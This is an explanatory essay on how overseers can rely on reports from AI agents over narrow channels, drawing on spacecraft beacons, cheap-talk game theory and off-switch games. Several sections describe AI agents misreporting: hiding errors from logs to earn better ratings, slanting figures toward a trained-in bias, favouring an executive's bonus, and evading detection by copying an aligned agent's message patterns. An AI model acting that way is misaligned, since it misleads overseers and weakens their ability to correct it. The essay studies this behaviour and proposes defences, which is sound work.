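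The theorem gives an average rate, but the time between messages also matters. If the overseer can make contact only once a day, the error doubles 24 times between messages. A daily message of slightly more than 24 bits would satisfy the theorem, and even a very poor link could carry it in a fraction of a second. But an error of 1 millimetre would grow to almost 17 kilometres before the next message arrived.

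Engineers can use this result directly when they know how fast an error grows, as they often do for vehicles and other machines. Nobody has such a figure for office work, where many mistakes, such as deleting the wrong folder, do not grow at all. But a wrong assumption about time zones in one report can spread if the agent bases ten more reports on that one.

The theorem counts only the information that has to come through the channel, so an agent that can detect its own error needs fewer bits from its overseer. It also needs fewer bits if the error grows more slowly. If an agent checks its work before building on it, and an error then doubles once a day instead of once an hour, the overseer needs to send only a little more than one bit a day.

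## How do spacecraft decide what to send to Earth?

Spacecraft teams have to compress data for links that are slow, shared and often unavailable. Many missions compete for time on the large antennas of NASA's Deep Space Network, and in the 1990s they used much of that time to receive routine health data, which mostly showed that everything was working. A team at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) therefore looked for a way to let a healthy spacecraft send almost nothing.

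*Beacon Monitor Operations Experiment* describes how DeCoste, Finley and colleagues tested their system on Deep Space 1, a probe launched in October 1998 to try out twelve new technologies. The probe checked its own condition and chose one of four radio tones to tell engineers how urgently it needed them.

### Four tones and silence

| Tone | Condition of the spacecraft | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
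| Nominal | Everything is working as expected | | None needed |
| Interesting | Something unusual but not urgent has happened | A device has reset to clear an error | Make contact when convenient |
| Important | The spacecraft may deteriorate or lose data | The memory is nearly full | Make contact within a certain time |
| Urgent | A critical part has failed and the spacecraft cannot recover alone | An engine mount is stuck | Make contact immediately |

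JPL's *Beacon Monitor Operations* gives examples in which engineers might need to make contact within a month of one of the two middle tones and within a week of the other. A tone is much easier to detect than ordinary data, so a smaller antenna can pick it up, usually within about 15 minutes. The team expected that tones could cut Deep Space 1's use of the large antennas from 48 hours to 18 hours every four weeks. Engineers could also learn of a fault sooner. Without tones, if the probe's engine shut down just after a weekly contact, they might not notice for a week, and the probe would miss its target asteroid if it lost more than a few weeks of thrust.

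If four tones were equally likely, each would carry two bits. If the nominal tone is sent 97% of the time and each of the other three 1% of the time, a tone carries only about 0.24 bits on average. The tones are still valuable because the rare ones change what people do. DeCoste and colleagues treat a tone as a command from the spacecraft to the ground. They warn that thinking of it as a small amount of data makes it easy to argue for sending a little more.

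Silence was effectively a fifth message, meaning that the tone system was off, the antenna was not pointing at Earth, or a fault had stopped the probe from sending. Sherwood, Wyatt and colleagues add in *Lessons Learned During Implementation and Early Operations of the DS1 Beacon Monitor* that a healthy spacecraft may sometimes have higher-priority tasks than reporting that it is healthy. Engineers therefore need to know how long ago the last tone came and what the earlier ones were.

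When a spacecraft signals only if it has a problem, silence is harder to interpret. The planners of SIRTF, a space telescope, considered using a single tone to mean that the telescope needed help, which could have cut the time to notice a fault from 12 hours to 2. But if no tone arrived, they could not have told whether the telescope was healthy or too badly damaged to send one. An office agent that sends messages only about problems has the same weakness, which a regular "all is well" message would fix.

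### The follow-up summary

When a tone called for contact, Deep Space 1 had a summary ready for the large antennas. It sent the most important parts first:

1. An overview of events since the last contact.
2. Episodes, which were detailed records from any sensor that had crossed an alarm limit and from related sensors, covering the time before and after.
3. Snapshots of all the sensors at long intervals, such as every 15 minutes.
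4. Data that engineers had requested in advance, such as readings during a manoeuvre.

An event-driven summary like this uses most of its bits to describe the periods when something happened. The snapshots give a rough idea of the other periods.

A faulty alarm can use up those bits. The team at first limited each episode to ten samples, two minutes apart, so that one sensor's repeated alarms wouldn't fill the memory. The episodes had too little detail, so for the next version the team planned to cap the number of episodes per sensor, which would allow 20 samples at six-second intervals.

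### Agreeing on what is normal

The radio tests went well despite some bad weather and equipment trouble on the ground, but deciding what should count as an alarm was much harder.

The team first switched on the summary software on 19 February 1999. They had set each alarm limit just outside the range of readings since launch, so there should have been few alarms. But several sensors triggered alarms almost at once, because many of the limits were in engineering units, such as degrees, while the software was comparing them with the sensors' raw numbers.

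The team corrected the units and tried again on 8 March, but some sensors that could only produce numbers from 0 to 255 showed negative values. The flight software was misreading the number format, so values from 128 to 255 came out as −128 to −1. If a sensor's normal range was 100 to 150, for example, the upper limit became −106, and no reading could fall within the limits. The team could work around the fault for some sensors by changing the limits, but the others had to wait for new software in June.

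By late March, temperature sensors were in alarm because the probe was getting colder as it moved away from the Sun. The cooling was normal, but the alarm limits were out of date.

Spacecraft engineers supplied new limits in June, but false alarms continued. The software read the sensors once a second, far more often than the probe normally sent readings to Earth, so it caught brief peaks that people had never seen. The probe also had to turn to take navigation pictures, which pushed temperature and power readings outside their usual ranges. The engineers confirmed that the readings were abnormal but expected.

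The software could already use different limits for different activities, but it recognised a manoeuvre only while the thrusters were firing to change the probe's speed. The team widened the definition to include turns. They also found that engineers usually supplied a single set of limits to cover all activities. Limits wide enough for the most extreme activity can hide a fault during a quiet period.

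ELMER, a learning system, offered an alternative to limits set by hand. It used four months of normal data to learn what to expect, and it monitored ten temperature sensors. It raised three alerts during the main mission. Two were false alarms while the spacecraft was taking navigation pictures, and nobody had explained the third when DeCoste and colleagues wrote their report. ELMER did better in a ground test, where it detected a heater switching on unexpectedly during a manoeuvre, although nobody had programmed it to look for that.

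A two-bit message works only if both ends use the same definition of normal. The tone's meaning depends on limits that people must keep up to date. Sherwood and colleagues point out that a device reset may be urgent early in a mission, when nobody expects it, and merely interesting later. Updating the limits also uses uplink capacity. The Deep Space 1 team had to send a file of about 15 kilobytes, as much data as 60,000 two-bit tones, even to change one limit.

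The experiment tested the sending of tones better than it tested the software's ability to choose them. The onboard software chose the tone in three test transmissions and picked "interesting" each time. The team never enabled the software that would have sent the urgent tone after a serious fault, and nobody relied on the summaries to judge the probe's health.

A more recent mission has used a beacon for much longer. New Horizons, which flew past Pluto in 2015, spent 321 days in hibernation from August 2025. Engineers sent no commands and retrieved no data during that time, but the onboard computer monitored the spacecraft's health and NASA received a status tone every week. According to NASA (2026), every tone meant that all was well, and the spacecraft woke in good health on 23 June 2026, when its signal took almost nine hours to reach Earth. The "all is well" tones were therefore right,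 but the tones that signal a problem went untested because there was no emergency.

### Sending a rough version first

New Horizons had the opposite problem at Pluto, with far too much data to send. NASA's *New Horizons Returns Last Bits of 2015 Flyby Data to Earth* (2016) reports that the spacecraft collected about 100 times more data during its closest approach than it could have sent home before flying on. NASA (2015) put the usual link speed at 1 to 4 kilobits per second, and Spaceflight Now's *Final Pluto data transmission received from flyby probe* (2016) gives an average of about 2 kilobits per second. At that average, sending the total of more than 50 gigabits (billions of bits) would take about 290 days without a break. The spacecraft also had to pause for manoeuvres and when other missions needed the antennas, so the last data arrived 15 months after the flyby.

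The New Horizons team programmed the spacecraft to send a few high-priority data sets in the days around its closest approach to Pluto. Only 1% of the science data reached Earth in the surrounding two weeks, according to The Planetary Society's *The New Horizons Pluto flyby LORRI data set*. If the spacecraft had failed soon afterwards, scientists would at least have had the data they had ranked highest.

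For the rest, the team planned coarse-first transmission. The Planetary Society's *Pretty Pictures* describes a plan to spend two months sending a compressed copy of everything, then send the same data in full. Alan Stern, the mission's lead scientist, dropped the first stage after seeing how badly compression had damaged some of the July images. The team expected sending the full version to take about a year.

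Starting again is wasteful and, in theory, sometimes unnecessary. Information theorists call data successively refinable if a rough report and a later correction together need no more bits than one detailed report. The records agent's 1,000 folders have this property when all errors count equally. The agent can first send the 328-bit report, in which 2% of the entries are wrong, and then a 141-bit correction if the overseer wants the exact list. The total is 469 bits, the same as sending the exact list at once, while starting again would take 797. Not all data has this property, and engineers have to design the compression so that the second message builds on the first.

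A preview can also save bits by letting people choose what to receive in full. A Mars rover takes new pictures every day, and its team may not need all of them. New Horizons, however, was going to send everything, so a preview would only have given scientists an earlier look.

The Curiosity rover's first pictures of its descent to Mars were thumbnails of 192 by 144 pixels, while the full frames measured 1,600 by 1,200, according to JPL's *New Mars Rover Beams Back Images Showing Its Descent*. One full frame has as many pixels as about 69 thumbnails. If a team used thumbnails to choose the best ten of 100 pictures, the 100 thumbnails and ten full frames would together take about as many bits as 11.4 full frames, assuming the same compression. The first colour view of the rover's surroundings also arrived as 130 thumbnails at one-eighth of full resolution, according to JPL's *NASA's Curiosity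 Beams Back a Color 360 of Gale Crater*.

Choosing from thumbnails takes at least one round trip, because someone has to look at them and reply. The spacecraft must also keep the originals. By Curiosity's 18th Martian day, all its full-size descent pictures had arrived, but they had been heavily compressed to save time. *Sol 18 Update on Curiosity from USGS Scientist Ken Herkenhoff* describes how the camera team then had the rover make better copies from the raw images, which was possible only because the rover had not deleted them.

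### Summarising and ranking on board

Some instruments produce so much data that the spacecraft has to do more of the selection itself. *Onboard Science Instrument Autonomy for the Detection of Microscopy Biosignatures* (Wronkiewicz, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes software for the Ocean Worlds Life Surveyor, a prototype set of instruments for finding microbes in water on icy moons. A 20-second video from one of its microscopes takes up about 1.26 gigabytes. Sending that video would take about three days at the 34 kilobits per second planned for one proposed mission to Saturn's moon Enceladus, even after compressing it as far as possible without losing detail.

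The software looks for particles that swim instead of drifting with the water:

1. It finds particles that stand out from the background in each frame.
2. It links their positions from frame to frame to form tracks.
3. It describes each track with 23 measurements, such as speed and changes of direction, and estimates the probability that the particle is swimming.
4. It prepares a summary with the tracks, close-up crops from the raw video, and a single picture that shows where and when things moved.

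On laboratory samples, the average summary was 1,888 times smaller than the raw video. A similar program for a microscope that detects glowing particles reduced its data by a factor of 2,247. Including more close-ups lowered these factors to 878 and 1,012, but the larger summary of the swimming video would still take only about six minutes to send from Enceladus.

The software also has to decide which summaries to send first. Each video gets a score between 0 and 1, which is highest when at least five particles are visible throughout and are almost certainly swimming. Ranking by this score alone could fill the downlink with near-copies of the same result, so the software also rewards novelty:

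priority = score × quality × [(1 − α) + α(1 − similarity)]

Here, quality is lower for videos with technical faults, and similarity is how closely the video resembles the most similar one already sent. The ground team sets α between 0 and 1 to control how much novelty counts.

Suppose two videos each have a quality of 1. The first scores 0.75 but has a similarity of 0.9 to one already sent, while the second scores 0.3 and has a similarity of 0.1. With α at 0, the first video goes next. With α at 1, the second goes next because its priority is 0.27 and the first's falls to 0.075.

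Wronkiewicz and colleagues tested the swimming detector on tracks that people had labelled. It gave a randomly chosen swimming particle a higher probability of swimming than a randomly chosen drifting one about 92% of the time. Finding complete tracks was harder, and the score was 0.57, where 1 is a perfect match with the human labels. The ranking of 41 laboratory videos put roughly three-quarters of pairs in the same order as the ranking based on those labels (a correlation of 0.53).

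### Keeping the unexpected

The ranking can undervalue what scientists would most want to see. In one laboratory video, at least five organisms swam in view for all 300 frames, which should give a score of 1. The software followed its best five tracks for only about 200 frames and gave them probabilities of 40–60%, for a score of about a third. The score was low partly because the organisms moved in slow curves, which were rare in the training data, and life on another world could easily move in ways that are rarer still.

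False alarms matter less as long as there is room to send them. Sending a video of drifting dust does little harm unless it displaces a video of living things, which could make the whole mission fail.

The designers therefore tried not to rely on the score alone. The novelty term gives unusual videos a chance of being sent, and the software also sends basic information about the videos it ranks low. Scientists can change a score or request a particular video, and their requests go to the front of the queue. The raw videos stay on board, so the ground team can have the software reprocess them with different settings.

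A week of tests at Mono Lake, a very salty lake in California, showed why the summaries need to include several kinds of evidence. The water held so many particles that their paths kept crossing, which made them hard for the software to track. But the pictures of where things moved do not depend on tracking, and the team looked through them and found two swimming organisms in about ten minutes. The organisms were visible for 12 seconds in several hours of video. The scientists had no time to review all the video by hand during the test, so the test did not establish how many organisms they missed.

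Sending only the software's conclusions would save even more bits. *In-Orbit Computing for Remote Sensing* (2026) compares two ways to make a map that labels each part of a satellite image. With only 0.1 bits per pixel for the downlink, a map made on board scored 0.60 for its overlap with the correct map, where 1 is perfect. A map made on the ground from a compressed image scored 0.28. The experiment was not run in flight, and it assumed that people knew in advance what the map should show. A scientist who later had a different question about the image would have only the labels to work with.

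### Recent flights

*Space AI* (2025) points out that onboard selection matters most on distant missions, where contact is rare and delays are long. Engineers can test it more easily near Earth, however. *The design and flight of the Payload for Ultrahigh Energy Observations (PUEO)* (2026) describes a balloon-borne telescope that recorded data faster than it could send them. The balloon might also have landed somewhere too remote to recover its data drives. Onboard software therefore looked for short, sharp signals. It ranked signals highest if 30% of their power fell within less than a tenth of the recorded time, and lower if that share took up to an eighth. The aim was to let scientists do a full analysis with only the data received by radio.

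A satellite can also reduce the data it must store and send by choosing what to record. *Flight of Dynamic Targeting on the CogniSAT-6 Spacecraft* (2025) describes a satellite that points its camera ahead, analyses the view on board, and uses the result to decide what to photograph as it passes overhead. By July 2025 it had used this method in orbit to avoid photographing clouds, according to *Real-Time Instrument Planning and Perception for Novel Measurements of Dynamic Phenomena* (2025). Wrongly skipping a picture is harder to correct than a bad ranking, because there is no raw image on board to request later.

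## Can an overseer rely on a report the agent writes about itself?

An agent that writes a short report chooses what to leave out. If it aims to help the overseer decide well, it will omit whatever matters least to the decision, as in the regret-weighted reports on folders. That omission is honest, though the agent can still misjudge what matters. But training may have taught the agent to write reports that people rate highly, which may not be the ones that inform them best. Or the agent may be pursuing a goal the overseer does not share, in which case it can steer the decision by what it omits.

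A single report with no bad news looks the same whether the agent had none or left it out, so the overseer has to know something about the agent's incentives or check its reports against the facts.

### A small difference in aims

Suppose an overseer has to decide what share of an archive to delete. The AI agent that manages the archive knows the right share, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. But its training rewarded it for freeing disk space, so it favours deleting five percentage points more than the overseer would want.

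If the overseer believed any figure the agent gave, the agent would do best by adding five points to the true figure. An overseer who knew this would subtract five, so the agent would do best by adding ten, and so on. Exact figures therefore become useless.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) works out how much can still get through. The agent can credibly report only which of a few ranges the true figure lies in. In the standard case, each side's loss is the square of the distance between what the overseer does and what that side wants. If *b* is the agent's bias as a fraction of the whole scale, the largest possible number of ranges is:

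*N* = −½ + ½√(1 + 2/*b*), rounded up

For a bias of 0.05 this is 2.7, which rounds up to three ranges. They are 0–13.3%, 13.3–46.7% and 46.7–100%, and the overseer deletes a percentage equal to the midpoint of the range the agent reports, which is 6.7%, 30% or 73.3%. If the true figure is 13.3%, the agent would like the overseer to delete 18.3%, which is equally far from 6.7% and 30%. The agent therefore prefers to report the lower range when the true figure is below 13.3% and the higher range when it is above, so it has no reason to lie.

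A choice among three messages can carry at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits. Here it carries 1.4 bits on average because the three ranges are not equally likely. A wider channel would not help, because the overseer could not believe any detail in a longer report beyond the range.

The overseer misses the right figure by about 12.6 points (the root-mean-square error), although the agent's bias is only five points. The agent also misses its own target by about 13.6 points, compared with five if it could commit to telling the truth. With a bias of one point, the report can distinguish up to seven ranges, and with a bias of 12 points, only two. At 25 points or more, the report conveys nothing.

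These results depend on the strong assumptions that the overseer knows the agent's bias, both sides reason perfectly, and a single agent reports a single number. They also assume that the agent cannot prove what it reports and that neither side can commit in advance to a way of reporting or responding. Even under these assumptions, three ranges is the best case, because there is always another equilibrium in which the overseer ignores every report.

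An overseer can avoid this problem by asking the agent for a comparison. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024) describes a seller who has two goods and gains equally from selling either. A buyer has no reason to believe the seller's claim that both are excellent, but can believe the seller about which is better. This information raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds and benefits the buyer. Similarly, an agent that wants approval for its work may rank its drafts honestly even when its ratings of them would be worthless. The ranking stops being reliable if the agent has even a slight preference among the drafts.

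Evidence helps much more. Suppose the agent can withhold records but cannot forge them, and the overseer assumes the worst about anything missing. An agent with a perfect record will show it. An agent with the next-best record must then show its own to avoid being judged as worse, and the same reasoning applies to each worse record. This argument fails if the agent might not have the evidence, or if showing it has a downside for the agent. A narrow channel creates this problem because, when there is room for only one document, the overseer can infer nothing from the absence of a second.

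*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) applies the same idea to ability tests, which an agent can fail on purpose but cannot pass without the ability. In the model, if more capable agents are also less biased, a designer who sets permissions according to test results can do as well as one who knows everything about the agent. If more capable agents are more biased, asking them about themselves is futile.

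Current language models send more informative messages than the 1982 model predicts. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) put eight language models in the agent's position and collected 39,569 messages. The language models mostly stated the true number plus their bias. At a bias of 0.12, their messages carried about 82% of the available information, while the 1982 model predicts 18%. Telling the language models to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference.

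An overseer who knows the size of such an exaggeration can subtract it, but one who believes the figure will do what the agent wants. The test also gave the models no reason to be vague, because the software that read their messages had learned to correct for the bias. When the researchers told the models how many ranges the theory allowed, Gemini 3.5 Flash gave a correct range in 84–99% of its messages. Some models can therefore be vague in the way the theory describes, but the experiment does not show whether they would be if they benefited from it.

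### Reports shaped by training to please

An agent can learn to mislead without any aims of its own. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) studies reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce results that people prefer. In the paper's setup, the agent sees everything that happens, but the person sees only part of it, such as a log file. The person has to guess the rest, so the training rewards whatever looks best to them.

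One of their examples is an agent that installs software and can keep error messages out of the log. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the installation succeeds half the time. Success is worth 10, a visible failure −5, and a hidden failure −6 because somebody has to discover it later. Doing nothing is worth 0. If the log shows neither success nor failure, the overseer thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure and otherwise assumes the agent never tried, so the overseer rates an empty log at −1.2.

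| | How good it looks on average | What it is worth on average |
|---|---|---|
| Install and show errors | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Install and hide errors | 4.4 | 2.0 |

Training on these ratings teaches the agent to hide errors, and would stop doing so only if the overseer became more than 83% sure that an empty log meant a hidden failure.

In what Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, the agent makes the overseer overestimate its results by more than the best policy would, and gets a better rating for it. The opposite fault is overjustification, in which the agent corrects the overseer's underestimate of its results but does worse work in the process. For example, a doctoral student might meet an adviser for an hour a week and need only 15 minutes to describe the past week. If the student spends the whole hour proving how hard they worked, they have no time left to plan what to do next. Similarly,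 an agent that fills its report on a narrow channel with proof of success leaves no room to discuss the next steps.

The paper proves that if the policies that look best differ from the ones that are best, an agent trained this way must show at least one of these faults. The proof assumes that feedback is unlimited and that the same events always look the same to the person.

A designer can try to correct for what the person could not see. Lang and colleagues did this in four simulated cases where ordinary training had failed. The agent learned the best policy in three of them, once by luck, according to the paper. In the fourth, the feedback could not distinguish a successful installation with errors hidden from one with errors shown. The method also requires the designer to know what the person believes on seeing each log, which is hard to find out.

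The slant may even favour the overseer, who may then be satisfied with a report that harms the organisation. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) describes 5,757 trials with eight leading models. When a model reported to a chief executive whose bonus was at stake, it cut long-term investment to boost short-term earnings. Its explanations often failed to identify the bonus as a conflict of interest. Explicitly telling models to disregard the bonus worked better than general disclosure or reminders about other stakeholders.

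### When the agent shares the overseer's goals

Shared goals do not guarantee that an agent will leave decisions to its overseer. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) models a robot that can act, switch itself off, or wait for a human to approve the action or switch the robot off. If the human knows everything relevant and decides rationally, a robot that is unsure what the human wants loses nothing by waiting.

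*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that the human knows everything. In its main example, an agent has a program for deleting files. Only the human knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, and only the agent knows which system the program suits. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the program is worth 0.

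| | Program for the old system | Program for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old system | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs the new system | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks "May I run it?" and can say nothing more, the human should agree only if the system is new, for an average of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the agent runs old-system programs without asking and asks only about the others, since the human then knows that a question means a new-system program. If the agent could also name the program type, it could ask every time and the average would rise to 2.

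More communication can make an agent ask less often. Garber and colleagues prove that, for any number of possible messages, there is a game in which adding one more makes the agent go from always asking to almost never asking.

A small invented example shows how this can happen. The records agent can tell what a folder contains, but only the overseer knows whether the organisation faces a tax audit, a lawsuit or a merger. All nine combinations are equally likely, keeping a folder is worth 0, and deleting it is worth:

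| | Drafts | Invoices | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax audit | +2 | −2 | +4 |
| Lawsuit | +2 | +4 | −2 |
| Merger | −1 | −5 | −5 |

- With no labels, the agent should ask about every folder. The overseer agrees unless there is a merger, and the average is 0.89.
- With two labels, the agent should delete drafts without asking and use the labels to distinguish invoices from contracts. The average is 1.22.
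- With three labels, it should again ask about every folder. The average is 1.33.

More labels never lower the best possible average, but the agent with two labels deletes drafts during a merger, which the overseer would have refused to allow. If the overseer also cares about something the numbers don't measure, such as keeping control, it may be worth requiring the agent to always ask, which here would lower the average only from 1.22 to 1.11.

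Garber and colleagues assume that answers take no time or effort, that the human is rational and that there is only one decision. They leave open how often such cases arise in practice. Their firmer result is that an agent that shares the human's goals can always defer without loss if it can tell the human everything it has observed.

### A question as a warning

In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, Tong (2026) models a game in which the agent and the overseer each have private information and asking carries a penalty. In Tong's example, a warehouse robot proposes to grab an item quickly from a high shelf. Its sensors can detect a broken bracket that the operator cannot see, but only the operator knows how much an accident would matter.

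For an operator who cares about safety, the grab is worth +430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is broken. The operator thinks there is a 30% chance that it is broken, which gives the grab an expected value of +49. The robot assigns a 50% chance that its operator would want to stop a dangerous grab, and asking reduces the payoff by 100.

When the robot knows that the shelf is broken, whether it should ask depends on how the operator will interpret the question:

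- If both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, it should ask whenever the chance that the operator would want to stop is above 100/840, or about 12%. The operator's earlier estimate of the hazard does not matter.
- If the operator treats the question as routine, the robot should ask only if the operator also already puts the chance of a hazard above 430/1,270, or about 34%.

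At 30%, an operator who treats the question as routine would let the robot continue, so the robot avoids the penalty for asking by not asking, and topples the shelf. If the robot and the operator had shared an understanding of what a question means, the average gain would have been 96 per decision, including decisions where the shelf is sound.

The operator may eventually learn from accidents, but those accidents do harm. The robot can also keep asking about hazards until the operator starts to take its questions seriously. If a benefit in the next round counts for 90% as much as one now, continuing to ask is better than never asking when the chance that the operator would want to stop is above about 13%.

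Tong's operator can only approve or stop an action, and both sides have the same goals. Still, the example suggests an easy improvement for office agents: labeling "I have found a problem" differently from a routine request for approval. The label will lose its value if the agent attaches it to everything.

### Checking reports against the facts

An overseer can use random checks without knowing the agent's motives. Suppose the records agent lists thousands of folders as unneeded and 2% of them are actually needed. The chance that 50 random checks find at least one error is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%. Raising that chance to 95% takes 149 checks. At two minutes per check, the overseer would spend about five hours, compared with 100 minutes for 50 checks.

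If 50 random checks find no errors, the error rate could still be nearly 6% (at 95% confidence), which is above the records agent's 4.8% threshold for deleting. Ruling out a rate above that threshold would take 62 checks with no errors. Random checks also often miss rare disasters. If one folder in a thousand is bad, 50 checks have only a 5% chance of finding a bad one. The overseer should therefore separately review every action that could do great and permanent harm.

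Someone other than the agent has to pick the sample of items to check, and has to draw it from the full records, because checking only the items a report mentions will never reveal what it left out. Counting good and bad reports can't replace these checks. *Friend or Foe* (2025) models a misaligned AI that sends each message as often as an aligned one would, so the counts would not distinguish the two.

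Checks can also change what training rewards. In the installation example, hiding a failure improves its rating from −5 to −1.2. If the overseer investigates some empty logs and rates each hidden failure they find at its true value of −6, they must investigate at least 79% of these failures to keep hiding from raising the average rating. If they rate each one at −50, about 8% is enough. But the agent also receives this harsh penalty whenever a checker mistakes an honest report for a dishonest one, and the penalty may push the agent towards overjustification.

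The overseer needs evidence to check the agent's report against, so the system should keep raw records even when it sends only a summary. These records take up storage but use little of the channel, since the overseer requests only the ones they want to see. The records must come from software that the agent cannot edit. If the agent can stop errors from reaching the log, keeping the log longer will not help. When an action is irreversible, the overseer may need to inspect the records before approving it.

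A second summariser can catch omissions if it works from the raw records rather than the first summary. To save the overseer's time, the software can show only the points on which the two summaries disagree. If each summariser misses an important fact 10% of the time and their mistakes are independent, both will miss it 1% of the time. If the summarisers are copies of the same model with the same blind spot, both may miss it close to 10% of the time.

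Penalising disagreement can also discourage lying. Wolitzky describes an arrangement in which two advisers both know the facts, and the decision-maker responds to any disagreement with an action that both dislike. Neither gains by lying if the other tells the truth. This works only if such an action exists and the advisers don't coordinate their lies. Halting an agent's work might be such an action, but the overseer would then lose a day's work whenever one summariser made an innocent mistake.

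The overseer may miss errors too, and planting known errors is a way to estimate how often. Suppose someone secretly adds 20 errors to the material and the overseer finds 14 of them, or 70%. If the overseer catches real errors at the same rate, 50 random checks of a list with 2% errors have only a 51% chance of exposing at least one, compared with 64% if the overseer never missed an error. At that rate, if the overseer has found seven real errors in the material, there are probably about ten in total.

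Twenty planted errors give only a rough measurement, since the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 88%. The measurement is also misleading if planted errors are easier to spot than real ones, and a reviewer's catch rate may fall with fatigue. Planted errors also take attention away from real work, and someone must remove them all before anybody acts on the report.

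## What should an agent do while it waits for an answer?

An overseer who checks the facts before approving an action keeps the agent waiting, which reduces the value of the answer. Suppose the records agent is about to ask about a folder that has a 10% chance of being needed. A reliable answer is worth 9. If asking reduces that value by 2 and each day of delay reduces it by 1, an answer that takes *d* days yields 9 − 2 − *d*. Asking is worthwhile only if the reply comes in less than seven days. If the agent expects to wait ten days, it should keep the folder without asking and continue its work.

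The calculation changes once the agent has asked, because it cannot recover the 2 it lost by asking. Suppose six days have passed and the agent learns that the reply will take three more. The exchange as a whole will lose 2, but the agent should still wait, since it will lose only 3 more by waiting and the answer is worth 9.

### Keeping an irreversible choice open

An agent that waits can still delete the folder later, while an agent that deletes it cannot change its mind. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, put a value on keeping such a choice open. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates their model. A planner can develop a piece of land now or later. Development is permanent, and the planner will learn only later whether the land is worth more developed or preserved.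 The option value of holding off is:

E[max(*D*, *P*)] − max(E[*D*], E[*P*])

*D* and *P* are the later benefits of developed and preserved land, and E means the average over everything the planner might learn. The first term is the average result for a planner who learns the facts before choosing. The second is for one who chooses now by comparing averages. The difference is never negative, like the value of any free answer. A planner who only compares averages ignores this value, and Fisher admits to ignoring it, like generations of other analysts.

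Option value is the value of information to someone who has not yet committed. For the records agent, deleting a folder corresponds to development and keeping it to preservation, so the option value is 9 for a folder with a 10% chance of being needed and 2 for one with a 1% chance. According to the OECD, option value exists only when the outcome is uncertain, the decision is irreversible and there is a chance to learn more. If the overseer will never reply and no other evidence will turn up, the agent gains nothing by waiting.

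*On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) separates the value that learning has for someone who has preserved the land from the net value of preserving it. An agent deciding whether to wait needs the net value. For the 1% folder, learning is worth 2, but asking and waiting a day loses 3, so the agent should delete the folder at once.

Option value is also why a default action should usually be reversible. If the agent deletes the 10% folder when no reply arrives, it loses 11 on average and a late answer is useless. If it keeps the folder, a late answer is still worth 9, minus any loss from further delay. Moving the folder to a recycle bin is better still if it can be restored at a loss of only 20. That default gains 7 on average without any answer, and the overseer can reverse it on returning. This works only if the bin keeps the folder until then. A bin that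 empties after 30 days would permanently delete the folder during a six-week absence.

### When standing still does harm

Stopping to wait for an answer can cause harm that can't be undone, for example when a driverless taxi stopped at a junction delays an ambulance behind it. On a Saturday in December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put many traffic lights out of action. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's driverless taxis can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request human confirmation that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and their requests created a backlog that delayed some replies. The waiting cars added to the congestion.

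Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and called the episode an "operational management failure". Such cars generally stop and ask for help when unsure. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that in an earthquake or fire, hundreds of frozen cars could block emergency crews.

Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when it first deployed its cars. During the blackout, it told the cars to pull over and park. Parking is a much better default than stopping in the road, because the car can still rejoin traffic and does less harm to everyone else while it waits. After the blackout, Waymo began giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively.

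### Deciding how long to wait

An agent has options between acting alone and waiting forever. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes plans that pass a decision from one party to another. In the plan written H(5)A, for example, the agent asks a human, waits up to five minutes, and then decides for itself. A plan can also include asking someone else or postponing the deadline.

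The expected value of asking and then acting at time *T* is:

Σ P(reply at *t*) × [*Q*_H − *W*(*t*)] + P(no reply by *T*) × [*Q*_A − *W*(*T*)]

The sum covers all times *t* up to *T*. *Q*_H and *Q*_A are the expected values of the human's and the agent's decisions, and *W*(*t*) is the loss from waiting until *t*.

Suppose there is an 80% chance that the records agent's overseer is at work, in which case they have a 50% chance of replying each day. Otherwise the overseer is on leave and will reply in 30 days. If the agent waits until it gets a reply, asking about the 10% folder has an expected value of −0.6 after subtracting the penalty for asking. If it keeps the folder after four days without a reply, the expected value is +2.45.

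Four days is the right limit because each day without a reply makes it more likely that the overseer is on leave. The chance of a reply the next day starts at 40% and falls to 33%, 25%, 17% and then 10% after four days. Each day of delay loses 1 unit of value and an answer is worth 9, so waiting another day is worthwhile only while the chance of a reply is above 11%.

Scerri and colleagues show that once an agent has asked a human to make a decision, it should never stop waiting and decide for itself if the chance of a reply stays constant and the losses from delay do not accelerate. For example, if the chance of a reply were 20% every day and each day of delay did the same harm, the agent would have as much reason to wait on the hundredth day as on the first. A timeout therefore makes sense when continued silence suggests that a reply has become less likely, or when each day of delay does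 more harm than the last.

Postponing the deadline is worthwhile if it reduces the expected loss from waiting by more than the loss the postponement itself causes. It helps most when the chance of a quick reply is moderate, because extra time does not help if the person is unreachable or would answer promptly anyway. In 70% of simulated cases with 3 to 25 possible decision-makers, the best plan involved passing the decision on more than once.

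### What the Electric Elves taught

Scerri and colleagues developed these plans after simpler rules had failed in their own office. In the Electric Elves project at the University of Southern California, each researcher had a software agent called Friday that could reschedule meetings, volunteer its user for presentations and order lunch.

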